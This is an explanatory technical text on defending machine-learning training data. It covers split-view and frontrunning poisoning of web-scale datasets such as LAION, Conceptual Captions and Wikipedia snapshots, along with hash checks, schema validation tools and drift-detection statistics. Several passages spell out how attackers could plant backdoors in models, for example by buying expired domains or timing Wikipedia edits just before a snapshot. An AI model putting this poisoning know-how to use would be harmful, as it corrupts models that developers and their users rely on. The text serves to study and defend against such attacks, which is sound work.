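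In late 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found that LAION-5B contained more than a thousand references to images of child abuse, and LAION withdrew the dataset. The following August, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It lists a hash of each image file next to the file's address, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*. By June 2026, the old web page for LAION-2B-en led to part of this version, which users can download after sharing their contact details. The NSA guidance of May 2025 covers split-view poisoning and, according to the summary by Periop Leader (2025), recommends that users of such data verify the hashes of the raw files.

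A developer in 2026 can therefore check most of the well-known image lists. But users have to turn on the check in img2dataset, and LAION made its hashes optional too. Carlini and colleagues think these checks are optional because many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one.

### The price of an exact match

Security and accuracy conflict here because websites often change their images for ordinary reasons. A site may compress its pictures to load faster, crop them to fit a new layout or upload sharper versions, and each of these changes alters the file's bytes and therefore its hash.

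Carlini and colleagues had a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions and downloaded the images again from the same addresses in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. A developer who enforced the hash check would discard the other 1.8 million and keep a third of the original dataset.

Almost all of those 1.8 million mismatches are probably false alarms, since the search for attacks on this dataset found only one speculator's advertisements. At the measured prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.08% of the dataset, or about 2,600 images, for $1,000. The check would discard nearly 700 changed images for every one that such an attacker could control. A developer with plenty of data may still find that worthwhile, but others understandably leave the check off.

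The loss can be even larger when the publisher hashes something derived from the file. RefinedGAW identifies each document by a hash of its extracted text, and its download tool checks this hash against the text extracted from the new copy. Idahl and colleagues found that 56% of the PDFs they could still download were byte-for-byte identical to the archived files. Only 36% of these identical files produced the same text, because the program that reads the pages doesn't always give the same output. A developer who relied on the text hashes would reject the other 64%, whereas a hash of the PDF file would have matched.

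A hash also cannot recover a file that has disappeared. The most reliable solution is for the publisher to distribute the images directly, which removes the delay between listing and download, but costs and legal problems rule this out for most large datasets. A developer can at least keep the first download and its hashes, and use that copy for later training runs.

A developer could instead use the test that Carlini and colleagues applied in their search, and reject a changed image only if its domain has also changed hands. In Conceptual Captions, this flagged at most three domains, even with exact hashes, and two of those were harmless because the registration had only lapsed briefly. The researchers looked only at domains with more than ten images, and they didn't propose the test as a filter. It would miss an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain, but it would let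 a developer keep most of the 1.8 million images.

### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is meant to stay nearly the same when an image changes only slightly. A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares and writes a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one, giving 64 bits. To compare two images, the developer counts the bits that differ and accepts the new image if the number is below a threshold, say 6. Saving a photograph again with stronger compression might flip one or two bits, while two unrelated photographs typically differ in about 32.

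With a perceptual hash check, the developer could keep many of the recompressed and resized images that an exact hash rejects, and would still catch most error notices and advertisements. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes for this purpose.

Perceptual hashes give little protection against an attacker, however. To tolerate small changes to an image, a perceptual hash has to change gradually, so an attacker can adjust an image a little at a time until its hash is close enough to the one on the list. This does not work with a cryptographic hash, because every small change scrambles it. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) describes an attack of this kind on the perceptual hashes in systems that search people's phones for illegal images. Its techniques give an image a chosen hash without visibly altering it, and they work especially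 well against hashes computed by a neural network. The hashing method can't be kept secret for a public dataset, because every developer needs it to run the check.

Carlini and colleagues conclude that switching to perceptual hashes would retain more data but would not meaningfully prevent poisoning. Perceptual hashes can still filter for link rot, alongside exact hashes or ownership records to guard against attackers.

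### Frontrunning poisoning

In split-view poisoning, the content changes after the publisher has looked at it. Frontrunning poisoning targets publishers that copy a website at set times and distribute the copy, called a snapshot. An attacker plants harmful content shortly before the snapshot is taken, so the copy includes it before anyone can remove it.

Wikipedia is the obvious target because anyone can edit it and language models learn from it. It supplied more than three quarters of the words used to train BERT, an early Google language model. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, often within minutes, so vandalising pages at random would rarely affect a training set. But Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site and instead offers snapshots, which for the English edition start on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software copies articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an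 outsider can estimate when it will reach a given article and edit it just before then. The bad edit stays in the snapshot even if volunteers remove it from the live site an hour later.

A hash is no help here. Wikipedia computes it from a snapshot that already contains the bad edit, and every faithful copy will match.

Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could get a bad edit into the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. They based this on 18 months of edit history and made no edits of their own. To measure how long bad edits last, they used the comments that volunteers leave when undoing edits. They counted an edit as successful only if it was made before the earliest moment the software could have copied the article and was still there at the latest possible moment.

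Some assumptions raise the estimate: it uses the timing that would have worked best in hindsight, and it ignores the limits on how fast one person can edit and the bans that would soon follow. Others lower it, because the researchers allowed only one attempt per article and used cautious bounds for the copying times. The 6.5% is better read as the chance that a single well-timed edit ends up in the copy than as the share of Wikipedia that one person could poison, which would be far smaller. Even so, a few hundred poisoned documents, a tiny share of Wikipedia's millions of articles, can be enough to plant a backdoor.

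The researchers analysed 35 non-English editions and found 22 easier to poison than the English one. The estimates range from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the timing easier to predict.

### Changing the timing

The attack depends on knowing when the software will copy an article, so one defence is to copy the articles in random order. The attacker then has to guess. Carlini and colleagues put the average time that volunteers take to find vandalism on the English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If the copying takes 24 hours, a bad edit made at a random moment is present for only 2.5 of them:

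share of articles protected = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.9

The researchers give the figure as 89.5%. The defence should take little extra work, since copying the English edition already takes nearly a day and only the order would have to change. But in calculating the figure, the researchers assume that the attacker doesn't restore the edit from another account each time a volunteer removes it.

As a more thorough defence, Wikipedia could copy an article, hold the copy for a day and then apply any corrections made in the meantime. In its edit history, volunteers caught 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Only corrections from trusted moderators should count, because otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good material.

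Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness when the researchers reported it. A developer could also apply the delay without Wikimedia's help. Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, so a developer could wait a day after the snapshot, check which captured edits volunteers have since undone, and remove those before training.

Both defences work less well on articles that few people watch, where a bad edit may last much longer than average. Neither helps if the volunteers see nothing wrong with the edit. An attacker could make a series of small changes that look reasonable to people and affect only what a model learns.

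### Common Crawl has no original

Common Crawl, a petabyte-scale public archive of web pages, is a main source of text for language models and supplied the image addresses in CommonPool. Like Wikipedia, it publishes snapshots, and a developer can check that a downloaded snapshot is intact. But Common Crawl lacks something that the defences against split-view and frontrunning poisoning all need.

A hash check protects against split-view poisoning only if somebody examined the hashed version before the attack. Common Crawl's first recorded version of a page is whatever the crawler received, and nobody has examined it. The timing defences depend on moderators who find and undo bad edits, and the web as a whole has no such moderators. The size of a change does not reliably indicate an attack, because the owner of a page may legitimately rewrite all of it overnight. Carlini and colleagues observe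 that any decision about which domains to trust is ad hoc.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" suggests looking for agreement between sites, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites instead of one, although an attacker with money could buy many domains. The paper leaves the details open because the right rule depends on how the developer processes the data.

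The rule would also discard whatever appears in only one place, which can be most of a collection. Idahl and colleagues compared their German documents with three other large German datasets and found no near-duplicate for 88% of their documents. Requiring a text to stay online for a while would discard many texts too. Only 32% of the distinct web-page texts in RefinedGAW appeared in more than one of its 26 half-yearly crawls, partly because each crawl reaches only about half of the sites' pages. An attacker who owns a domain can renew its registration each year and keep a poisoned page online for as long as the rule requires.

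## Checking each batch against declared rules

A developer who has no trusted original to compare a batch with can still check that the batch has the right form. The usual tool is a schema, a machine-readable statement of which fields, types and values the data should have. Suppose an online shop trains a model to predict which orders customers will cancel, and adds each day's orders to the training data. Its schema might look like this:

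| Field | Type | Present in at least | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| order_id | text | 100% of records | any |
| payment | text | 100% | card, invoice, voucher |
| price | number | 100% | 0.01 to 5,000 |
| age | whole number | 60% | 18 to 110 |
| past_orders | whole number | 100% | any |
| cancelled | yes/no | 100% | yes, no |

Customers may leave out their age, so the schema requires a value for that field in at least 60% of records, not all of them. Nobody thought to set limits on the number of past orders.

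The last field is the label, the answer the model learns to predict. The shop knows the label only after an order is placed, so live orders don't have one. Some tools therefore let a developer mark a field as required in training data and absent from live data, so that one schema works for both.

### One batch through TensorFlow Data Validation

Google built TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV) to run such checks on its own models' data. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) reports that hundreds of Google's product teams were using the system to check several petabytes of data a day. One part of the system computes statistics on a batch, a second compares them with the schema, and a third tests the training code.

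Suppose 10,000 orders arrive at the shop. TFDV counts how many records contain each field, finds the smallest and largest numbers, and lists the text values with their frequencies. It finds 6,900 payments by card, 2,400 by invoice, 650 by voucher and 50 by "wallet". Only 4,100 orders include an age. Comparing these statistics with the schema produces two alerts, one for an unexpected payment value in 0.5% of the records and one for a field that is present in 41% of them instead of 60%.

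An engineer then has to decide whether the data or the schema is wrong. If the shop started accepting phone wallets on Monday, the data is right and the schema is out of date. TFDV proposes the edit, and the engineer adds "wallet" to the list. The ages are missing because a new order form doesn't send them. Here the schema is right, so the engineer holds back the batch, repairs the form and fills in the ages from the customers' accounts.

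Few developers write a schema from scratch. TFDV can infer a first version from the statistics of an existing dataset, but the TensorFlow guide calls the result "best-effort" and says users are expected to review and correct it. The guide also recommends keeping the schema under version control. Colleagues can then review each change and look up who allowed "wallet" and when.

### A valid value that is wrong

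Zinkevich and colleagues illustrate the need for these checks with a fault that causes no crash. A model receives a whole-number field that the surrounding software fetches from another system. An engineer reorganises that software and introduces a bug that makes the fetch fail for some requests. For those requests, the software fills the field with its error value, −1.

In the shop, the field could be the number of past orders. A customer can't have placed −1 orders, but −1 is a whole number and the field isn't empty, so the batch satisfies the schema above. The model also accepts the value, but its predictions for the affected customers are less accurate.

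The fault then enters the training data. The company records the live requests, adds the outcomes once known, and trains the next day's model on the result. Discarding one bad batch doesn't help for long, because every later batch contains the same error until somebody repairs the call.

A declared minimum of 0 for the field would stop the first bad batch, but this rule works only if −1 is never a valid value. If the field were the change in a customer's balance, −1 would be an ordinary value, and only a comparison with earlier batches could show that it had suddenly become common.

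The third part of Google's system checks for assumptions in the training code that are missing from the schema. It generates artificial records that obey the schema and runs the training code on them. In the paper's example, the schema allows a count to be any whole number, but the code takes its logarithm, which works only for positive numbers. The generator eventually produces a zero or a negative number and the code fails. The engineer can then add the missing limit to the schema. The test finds an assumption only if violating it causes an error, so code that feeds −1 straight into the model would pass.

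Rules about missing fields can also be useful. The recommendations team for Google's app store used the system and found that a few fields were present in the training data but always missing from the logs of live requests. Fixing this raised the rate at which visitors to the store's main page installed apps by 2%.

### Alerts in 700 pipelines

Zinkevich and colleagues also examined more than 700 of Google's pipelines, the automated sequences of steps that turn incoming data into a trained model. For each type of alert, they counted the pipelines whose schema could trigger it and the pipelines where it fired at least once in 30 days. They considered an alert fixed if it fired one day and no alert of that type fired the next.

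| Alert | Schema could raise it | Fired | Fixed, if it fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field in the data but not in the schema | 100% | 10% | 65% |
| Field in the schema but not in the data | 97% | 6% | 53% |
| Text value not on the allowed list | 45% | 6% | 66% |
| Field present in too few records | 97% | 3% | 82% |
| No data at all | 100% | 3% | 65% |
| Number outside the allowed range | 67% | 1% | 77% |
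| Wrong type | 98% | under 1% | 100% |

The most common alert was for a new field, which in most cases an engineer had probably added on purpose. Wrong types were rare.

The last column is encouraging but does not show that engineers repaired the data. An alert also stops when a team edits the schema to allow the new values, or when a temporary fault goes away by itself. But the count misses a repair if another fault of the same type appears the next day.

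The second column matters more for the −1 fault. A third of the pipelines had no numeric range that could raise an alert, so they had no rule of this type to catch the fault. More than half had no list of allowed text values either. Most teams edited their schemas by hand only a few times, which suggests that upkeep is light, though it may also mean that few teams went back to add stricter rules.

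### Deequ and unit tests for data

Programmers check software with unit tests, small automatic tests that each confirm one expected behaviour. In *Deequ*, Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues applied the same idea to data at Amazon in 2018. The developer writes a list of checks as a short program, instead of describing the data in a schema, and the program runs whenever new data arrives.

Their example is a model that predicts whether people will click on film trailers. One check requires every trailer to last between 30 and 300 seconds. If somebody starts recording lengths in milliseconds, a two-minute trailer becomes 120,000 and the check fails. It also fails if software replaces missing lengths with 0, as many programming languages do by default. Other checks require a genre in every record, allow only genres that occurred in the training data, and reject a batch with more distinct films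 than the company has. If any check fails, the program stops the pipeline and notifies an engineer, and the data can go into quarantine.

Deequ works out which statistics the checks need, then computes as many as possible in one pass, which makes it practical for tables with billions of rows. For data that grows every day, it can update the earlier statistics without rereading the old data. It can also suggest checks based on an existing dataset.

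A developer can add custom code to a Deequ test, so the checks can be more specific than a schema's, but somebody still has to think of them. *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) points out that engineers using TFDV or Deequ write rules one column at a time and have to guess the thresholds, which is slow for a table with hundreds of columns. Its method derives the rules from the statistics of past batches instead.

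### Which tools people use in 2026

In *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2021 review from Amazon, Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues knew of no widely adopted validation tool for machine learning. By April 2026, *PrismaDV* described the tools TFDV, Deequ and Great Expectations as widely used in industry. In interviews for *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), practitioners described looking over the data themselves while they experiment, then replacing this with automatic tests when the model goes into regular use. These tests check value ranges, expected fields and missing data, and some are meant to stop the pipeline.

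Google has stopped extending TFDV and will limit future work to security and bug fixes, compatibility with newer versions of other software, and critical fixes from outside contributors (Kuppala and Witcher, 2026, *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21*). A team that already uses TFDV can safely keep it, but a team starting fresh would probably do better with another tool.

Deequ is better maintained. SourceForge (2026) lists a March 30 release with several fixes. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells Glue Data Quality, a service built on Deequ that lets people who don't program write rules in a simple language. AWS was still adding functions to the service in July 2026.

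Great Expectations (2026) announced in May that the credit-scoring company FICO was buying its paid cloud service, which would close to the public on June 1. The free version continues, and Fivetran (2026), a company that sells software for moving data, plans to take over its maintenance and hire engineers who have worked on it. In September 2025, Soda (2025) released a new version of Soda Core, another free tool, built around "data contracts", in which the supplier and the user of a dataset agree on the rules in writing.

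### When people weaken the rules

When a failed check stops a product from updating, the engineer on call wants to get it running again. Biessmann and colleagues describe a common shortcut, which is to declare a numeric field as text. Any value can be stored as text, so the type check always passes and no longer detects errors. Software that guesses types can also introduce errors. The review cites a finding that about a fifth of papers in leading genomics journals contained conversion errors caused by Excel, which turns some gene names into dates.

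Many programs can't handle missing values, so teams take a similar shortcut and fill the gaps with a plausible value before the check runs. If the shop's software entered 40 for every missing age, the field would be 100% full and within its range. The batch would pass the schema check even on the day the order form stopped sending ages.

### Rules learned from bad data

Inferring a schema from existing data assumes that the data is sound. If the call for past orders was already failing when the shop collected its first dataset, a tool that infers ranges will set the minimum at −1, and later batches with the same fault will pass. A field missing from half of the records will likewise look optional. A new schema therefore needs review by a person who knows what the fields mean.

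Newer tools that use language models partly avoid this. PrismaDV reads the code that will use the data, infers what that code assumes, and writes the corresponding checks. It could therefore write a check that the number of past orders is not negative, even if the data contains −1. But according to *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026), which demonstrates the system, PrismaDV then discards every check that fails on its data sample. That removes many mistaken checks, but it would also remove the correct check on past orders.

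Inferred rules can also be too strict. Song observes that a pattern that fits all the values seen so far may reject valid values that arrive later. If every order number in the first dataset begins with 2026-11, a tool may infer that all order numbers do, and raise an alarm when December's orders begin with 2026-12.

Developers who get false alarms like this are tempted to let the schema update itself. By default, TFDV keeps using a schema once it has generated one, but a developer could accept every proposed edit automatically or infer a new schema from each batch. An attacker who introduces a new value would then trigger at most one alert before the value joined the allowed list. A person who approves dozens of harmless edits a month may also approve the attacker's value without checking it carefully.

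Thresholds that follow recent data have the same weakness. Glue Data Quality lets a developer compare a batch's row count with the average of the last ten batches. Suppose a rule requires each new batch to have at least 80% of that average. If a faulty source loses 3% of its rows every day, each batch still has at least 84% of the average and passes. After 30 days, 60% of the rows are gone without an alert. A fixed minimum alongside the moving one would catch this.

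### Poison that obeys the rules

Even a carefully written schema will accept an attacker's records if they are valid. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) tested backdoors in models trained on tables, including triggers made of common values well within the normal range. Records with such a trigger can satisfy every rule about ranges and allowed values.

Wrong labels pass these checks just as easily. In Dahme's experiment with traffic sounds, the 48 truck clips relabelled as cars would have passed a check of the label field, since "car" is a permitted label. A rule can sometimes catch a contradiction between two fields, such as a postcode that doesn't belong to the city. Biessmann and colleagues describe methods that learn such relationships automatically, though they were not widely used in machine-learning pipelines by 2021. These methods would not have caught the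 relabelled trucks, because only someone who listened to the recordings, or a model trained on correct labels, could tell that the labels were wrong.

A schema can check the least when the data is free text. For a collection of web pages, it can require each page to have an address, a date and some text of a reasonable length in an expected language, but a poisoned page can meet all of those requirements.

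## Comparing a new batch's distribution with earlier data

A batch can satisfy every rule in its schema and still differ from earlier batches. Suppose customers of the online shop normally pay for 5% of orders with vouchers, and one morning the share is 10%. "Voucher" is an allowed value, so the schema check passes. The shop may have started a promotion, a bug may be recording card payments as vouchers, or somebody may be redeeming forged ones. To notice the change, the developer has to compare the batch's distribution (the share of records with each value) with that of reference data.

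Many measures reduce the difference between two distributions to one number, and a change that warrants an alarm under one measure often does not under another.

### One field, four measures

Suppose the reference shares come from several months of orders, and 10,000 new orders arrive:

| Payment | Reference share (q) | New share (p) | Expected orders (E) | Observed orders (O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
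| Card | 0.70 | 0.65 | 7,000 | 6,500 |
| Invoice | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Voucher | 0.05 | 0.10 | 500 | 1,000 |

The simplest measure is the largest change in any value's share:

L∞ = max |pᵢ − qᵢ| = 0.05

Google's engineers chose this measure for TFDV because a product team can understand its threshold. The shop could decide, for example, that no payment method's share may change by more than one percentage point. But the measure works badly for fields with many values. A shop with 1,000 equally popular products could replace all of them overnight, and no product's share would change by more than 0.1 percentage points.

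The chi-squared test compares the observed counts with the expected ones:

X² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ = 500²/7,000 + 0 + 500²/500 ≈ 536

If customers' habits haven't changed, X² exceeds 9.21 by chance in only 1% of batches with three categories, so 536 is clear evidence that the distribution has changed. Card and voucher orders each changed by 500, but cards contribute 36 to the total and vouchers contribute 500. Dividing by the expected count makes the test much more sensitive to changes in rare values.

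Banks prefer the population stability index (PSI), which they use to check whether today's loan applicants still resemble the people on whom they built a credit-scoring model:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) = 0.004 + 0 + 0.035 ≈ 0.038

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. The PSI for the doubling of voucher payments is therefore far too low to raise an alarm. The rule ignores both the number of records and the number of categories, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. The PSI also becomes infinite when a value appears in only one of the two datasets, as would have happened with 50 wallet orders on the first day that the shop accepted phone wallets. Software often avoids this by replacing zero with a small number,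 but then the result depends on the number the programmer picked.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence has no such problem, because it compares each distribution with the average of the two, mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ) ≈ 0.007

The divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no value in common. Suppose you toss a fair coin to choose between the old and new data, then draw one record from the chosen set. The divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that the record's value gives about which set it came from. At 0.007 bits, a single order's payment method gives almost no information about which set the order came from.

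### Fields that contain numbers

A developer can sort prices or ages into ranges and apply the same measures, but the result then depends on where the ranges begin and end. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test avoids this. It uses F(x), the share of records with a value of x or less, and finds the point where the old and new shares differ most:

D = max |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

If 40% of last month's customers were 30 or younger and 52% of today's are, D is at least 0.12.

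The test can also catch the fault from the previous section, in which a failed call fills in −1 for the number of past orders. Suppose the call fails at random for 3% of orders. Then 3% of the new values are −1 or less and none of the old ones are, so D is 0.03. With 10,000 records in each dataset, the test raises an alarm at the 1% level when D is above about 0.023, so it would detect this fault.

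D would be the same if the faulty software wrote −1,000,000, because the KS test does not measure how far the values have moved. The Wasserstein distance does, because it is the whole area between the two curves rather than the largest gap. Neither measure suits categories without a natural order, such as card, invoice and voucher, because "at or below voucher" has no meaning.

### Many fields at once

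All of these measures compare one field at a time, so they can't detect a change in how fields relate. Suppose the shop's vouchers used to come mainly from customers under 30 and now come mainly from customers over 60. If the total number of vouchers and the distribution of ages stay the same, the new batch will pass every test that checks a single field. But a model that learned to associate vouchers with young customers will make worse predictions.

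Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It needs a function k that says how similar two records are, and the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖u − v‖ is the distance between the two records when each is written as a list of numbers. Identical records have a similarity of 1, and records far apart have a similarity close to 0. The measure then combines three averages:

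MMD² = average k(new, new) + average k(ref, ref) − 2 × average k(new, ref)

If the new batch and the earlier data come from the same distribution, a new record is on average as similar to old records as to other new ones, and the terms cancel out. If the new records resemble each other more than they resemble the old ones, the result is positive.

The width σ determines which distances count as close. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses a common rule that sets σ² to the median squared distance between pairs of records. To set an alarm threshold, the developer can pool the old and new records, split them at random several hundred times and compute MMD² for each split. The MMD² between the actual old and new records is suspicious if it exceeds 99% of the values from the random splits.

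Comparing 10,000 new records with 10,000 old ones using MMD takes 100 million similarity calculations, so exact versions usually run on samples of a few thousand. The result also depends on how the developer turns records into numbers. A price in cents can outweigh an age in years because its numbers are larger. For images, texts or programs, developers typically compare numerical summaries produced by another model. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) warns that the same test can give different results with different summaries.

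### Significant changes can be tiny

The shop's new orders gave a huge chi-squared value and a small PSI. Suppose only 100 orders had arrived, with the same shares:

| Measure | 10,000 orders | 100 orders | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change in share | 0.05 | 0.05 | Developer's choice |
| Chi-squared | 536 | 5.4 | 9.21 at the 1% level |
| PSI | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.25 by rule of thumb |
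| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.007 | 0.007 | Developer's choice |

Only chi-squared changes, because it measures how hard the difference is to explain by chance. With 100 orders, five extra vouchers could easily arise by chance, which produces a value of 5.4 or more in about 7% of batches. With 10,000 orders, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The other three measure only the size of the difference.

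With enough data, a significance test will detect differences that nobody cares about. du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers were 50% men when it built its model and 50.5% men later, with 100,000 customers in each sample. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, meaning that chance would produce a difference this large only about once in 670 samples. Their alternative is an effect size, which leaves out the number of records:

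γ = |p − q| / √(q(1 − q)) = 0.005 / 0.5 = 0.01

They treat an average effect size above 0.1 as a change that matters in practice, so 0.01 would not count.

Zinkevich and colleagues showed that, at Google's scale, a chi-squared test can raise an alarm over a very small change in the data. They generated 100 million random numbers from a bell curve, then replaced 10,000 of them, or 0.01%, with numbers from a wider bell curve. They expected a machine-learning model to tolerate so little noise, but the test raised an alarm at the 1% level in 7 of 10 trials. Real data without errors gave similar results. This was one of their reasons for instead measuring the largest change in any one value's share of the data, which could not exceed 0.0001 in this experiment.

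A developer can set an alarm to trigger only when a change is both statistically significant and large enough to affect the model. The significance test then screens out chance differences in small batches, and the size threshold screens out trivial differences in large ones.

### A hundred false alarms a day

At the 1% level, a test wrongly flags 1% of unchanged features. That sounds strict, but a large recommendation model may have 10,000 features, and testing each of them gives

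10,000 × 0.01 = 100 false alarms

for every batch, even if nothing has changed. Correlations between the features don't alter this average. They only make the false alarms arrive in clusters, with few on most days and several hundred on others.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 10,000 features, each test then runs at a level of 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, and the chance of any false alarm in the batch is at most 1%. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. If a feature is normally "yes" in half of the records, its share in a batch of 10,000 records would have to move by about 1.3 percentage points to trigger a single test at the 1% level, and by about 2.4 points after the correction.

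Testing the same feature every day has a similar effect. At the 5% level, a feature that hasn't changed has a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm within 30 days, if the days are independent. *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (Ackerman, Raz and colleagues, 2021) explains that an ordinary test has its stated error rate only if the developer fixes the number of records in advance and doesn't look at the result until they have all arrived. The paper instead uses sequential tests, which let the developer check the result after every new record. Their thresholds keep the chance of a false alarm the same at each step, given no earlier alarm.

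### Comparing a Monday with other days

The arithmetic above assumes that unchanged data varies only by chance, but real data also varies with the calendar. Suppose the shop's average order is about 40 euros on weekdays, 60 on Saturdays and 58 on Sundays. Comparing each day with the day before will show a 31% drop every Monday. Comparing each day with the past week's average, about 45 euros, avoids that false alarm but can hide a real fault. If a bug raises Monday's average to 50 euros, it will be only about 5 euros above the weekly average, although no day in the past week had an average near 50.

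Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, therefore keep a separate summary of each day, an approach they call partition summarization. They compare Monday's summary with each earlier day's, including Sundays and Thursdays as well as Mondays. The faulty Monday at 50 euros then stands out because the most similar days differ from it by 8 euros. Summaries also take little storage, and a company can keep them after deleting the raw data for privacy reasons.

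Their method, GATE, has to deal with tens of thousands of features, many of which measure nearly the same thing. One feature may record whether a person watched a video for one second, another whether they watched for two, and so on. A single fault or a single harmless change can affect them all. GATE works as follows:

1. It groups features whose summaries tend to rise and fall together.
2. For each feature, it computes six statistics: the share of records with a value, the mean, the standard deviation, the number of distinct values, the share of the most common value, and the Wasserstein distance from the previous day.
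3. It expresses each statistic as the number of standard deviations from its average over the past seven days, then averages the sizes of these deviations within each group.
4. It measures how far the resulting list of numbers is from those of the most similar earlier days, leaving out days already known to be bad, and raises an alarm if the average distance is too large.

An engineer can then see which group of features changed most and what it contains. In one case, a model had performed badly for several days, and most of its more than 10,000 features had at least one odd statistic. The most anomalous group contained mostly audio features, which led the engineers to a bug in the audio.

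Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two recommendation pipelines at their company, with about a month of data from each. They compared it with an earlier method that doesn't group features, setting each method's threshold so that it caught 90% of the bad days. At those thresholds, the precision of GATE's alarms was 2.9 times as high as the earlier method's on one pipeline and 1.3 times as high on the other. Averaged over all possible thresholds, GATE's precision was 2.3 times as high on the first pipeline but only 0.9 times as high on the second.

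The gain is useful, but the first pipeline had only about 5 to 10 bad days in a month, depending on how strict the definition was, so one or two more alarms could change the result noticeably. The second pipeline failed on roughly half of all days, which makes high precision easier to achieve for any method. A day counted as bad only if the model's predictions got worse or the number of clicks fell, so a day with a backdoor that left ordinary predictions intact would have counted as good.

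Microsoft tested the general approach more widely in *Auto-Validate by-History*, on 2,000 of its production pipelines. This method also sets its checks from the statistics of past runs.

### Tests of drift detectors in 2026

Researchers have recently measured how often these methods raise false alarms and how small a change they can find. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features. Each day's batch was a random sample of the reference data, so every alarm was false. The table gives the average number of days with an alarm:

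| Records per day | PSI | KS test | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

PSI was useless for small batches. Singh divided each feature into ten groups and used an alarm threshold of 0.2. With 50 records, each group has about five members, so one or two more or fewer make a large relative difference. In theory, chance alone gives an average PSI of roughly (groups − 1)/records, which is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200. At 50 records, the average feature is therefore almost at the threshold even if its distribution hasn't changed.

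Singh then gradually raised the ages in the data by up to 20 years. The KS test detected the largest shift on up to 90% of the days, while MMD with its default settings detected almost nothing. Only one of the 14 features had changed, and such a change is easy to miss when comparing whole records. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed counts are the same with and without it, so the experiment provides little evidence about the correction. The test conditions were also easy, since random samples don't vary with weekends or holidays.

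The ranking was reversed in a much larger test at Trendyol, a Turkish online marketplace. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) added artificial changes to a 137.5-million-row table that feeds the company's recommendation system, then compared five tests on 11 columns. They used a fast approximation of MMD that converts each row into 200 numbers and compares the averages, so computation grows in proportion to the number of rows, not its square. For strong changes, the approximation flagged 80.4% of the affected parts of the data and 3.2% of the unaffected parts, a false positive rate that would give a daily check about one false alarm a month.

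The KS test, applied to each column separately, raised an alarm every time, whether or not anything had changed. Some columns behaved like identification numbers, and the researchers had sampled the reference data differently from the new data, so the values in those columns always differed between the two. Order numbers in the shop would cause the same problem, because each new batch has higher numbers than all earlier ones. A developer has to exclude such columns for the test to be useful.

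Neither MMD nor the next-best test reliably detected weaker changes, which altered only 0.29% to 0.57% of the rows. Asadi (2026), in *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, found a similar decline when mixing anomalous records into seven public datasets. Each detector's score in this experiment was the chance that it rated a contaminated window of data as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. When 2% of the records were anomalous, none of eight general detectors, including MMD, averaged above 0.73.

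Asadi's own statistic averaged 0.86. It first finds the clusters in the normal records, then measures the share of new records that fall outside all of them. A few strange records affect this share more than they affect a comparison of averages. But the statistic can't detect a change in the relative sizes of the known clusters, so it would miss the shop's extra vouchers.

### How far poison can shift a distribution

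The weakness against small contamination follows from simple arithmetic. Let e be the share of a batch that an attacker has poisoned. Let q(v) be the probability of some value v among the clean records and r(v) its probability among the poisoned ones. In the whole batch, the probability of v is

p(v) = (1 − e) q(v) + e r(v)

Subtracting q(v) gives the shift that the poison causes:

p(v) − q(v) = e (r(v) − q(v))

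Both r(v) and q(v) are between 0 and 1, so their difference can't be larger than 1. Therefore

|p(v) − q(v)| ≤ e

Poisoning 1% of a batch can change any value's probability by at most one percentage point. The shift reaches that size only if every poisoned record has the same value and no clean record has it. An attacker who uses ordinary values causes a much smaller shift.

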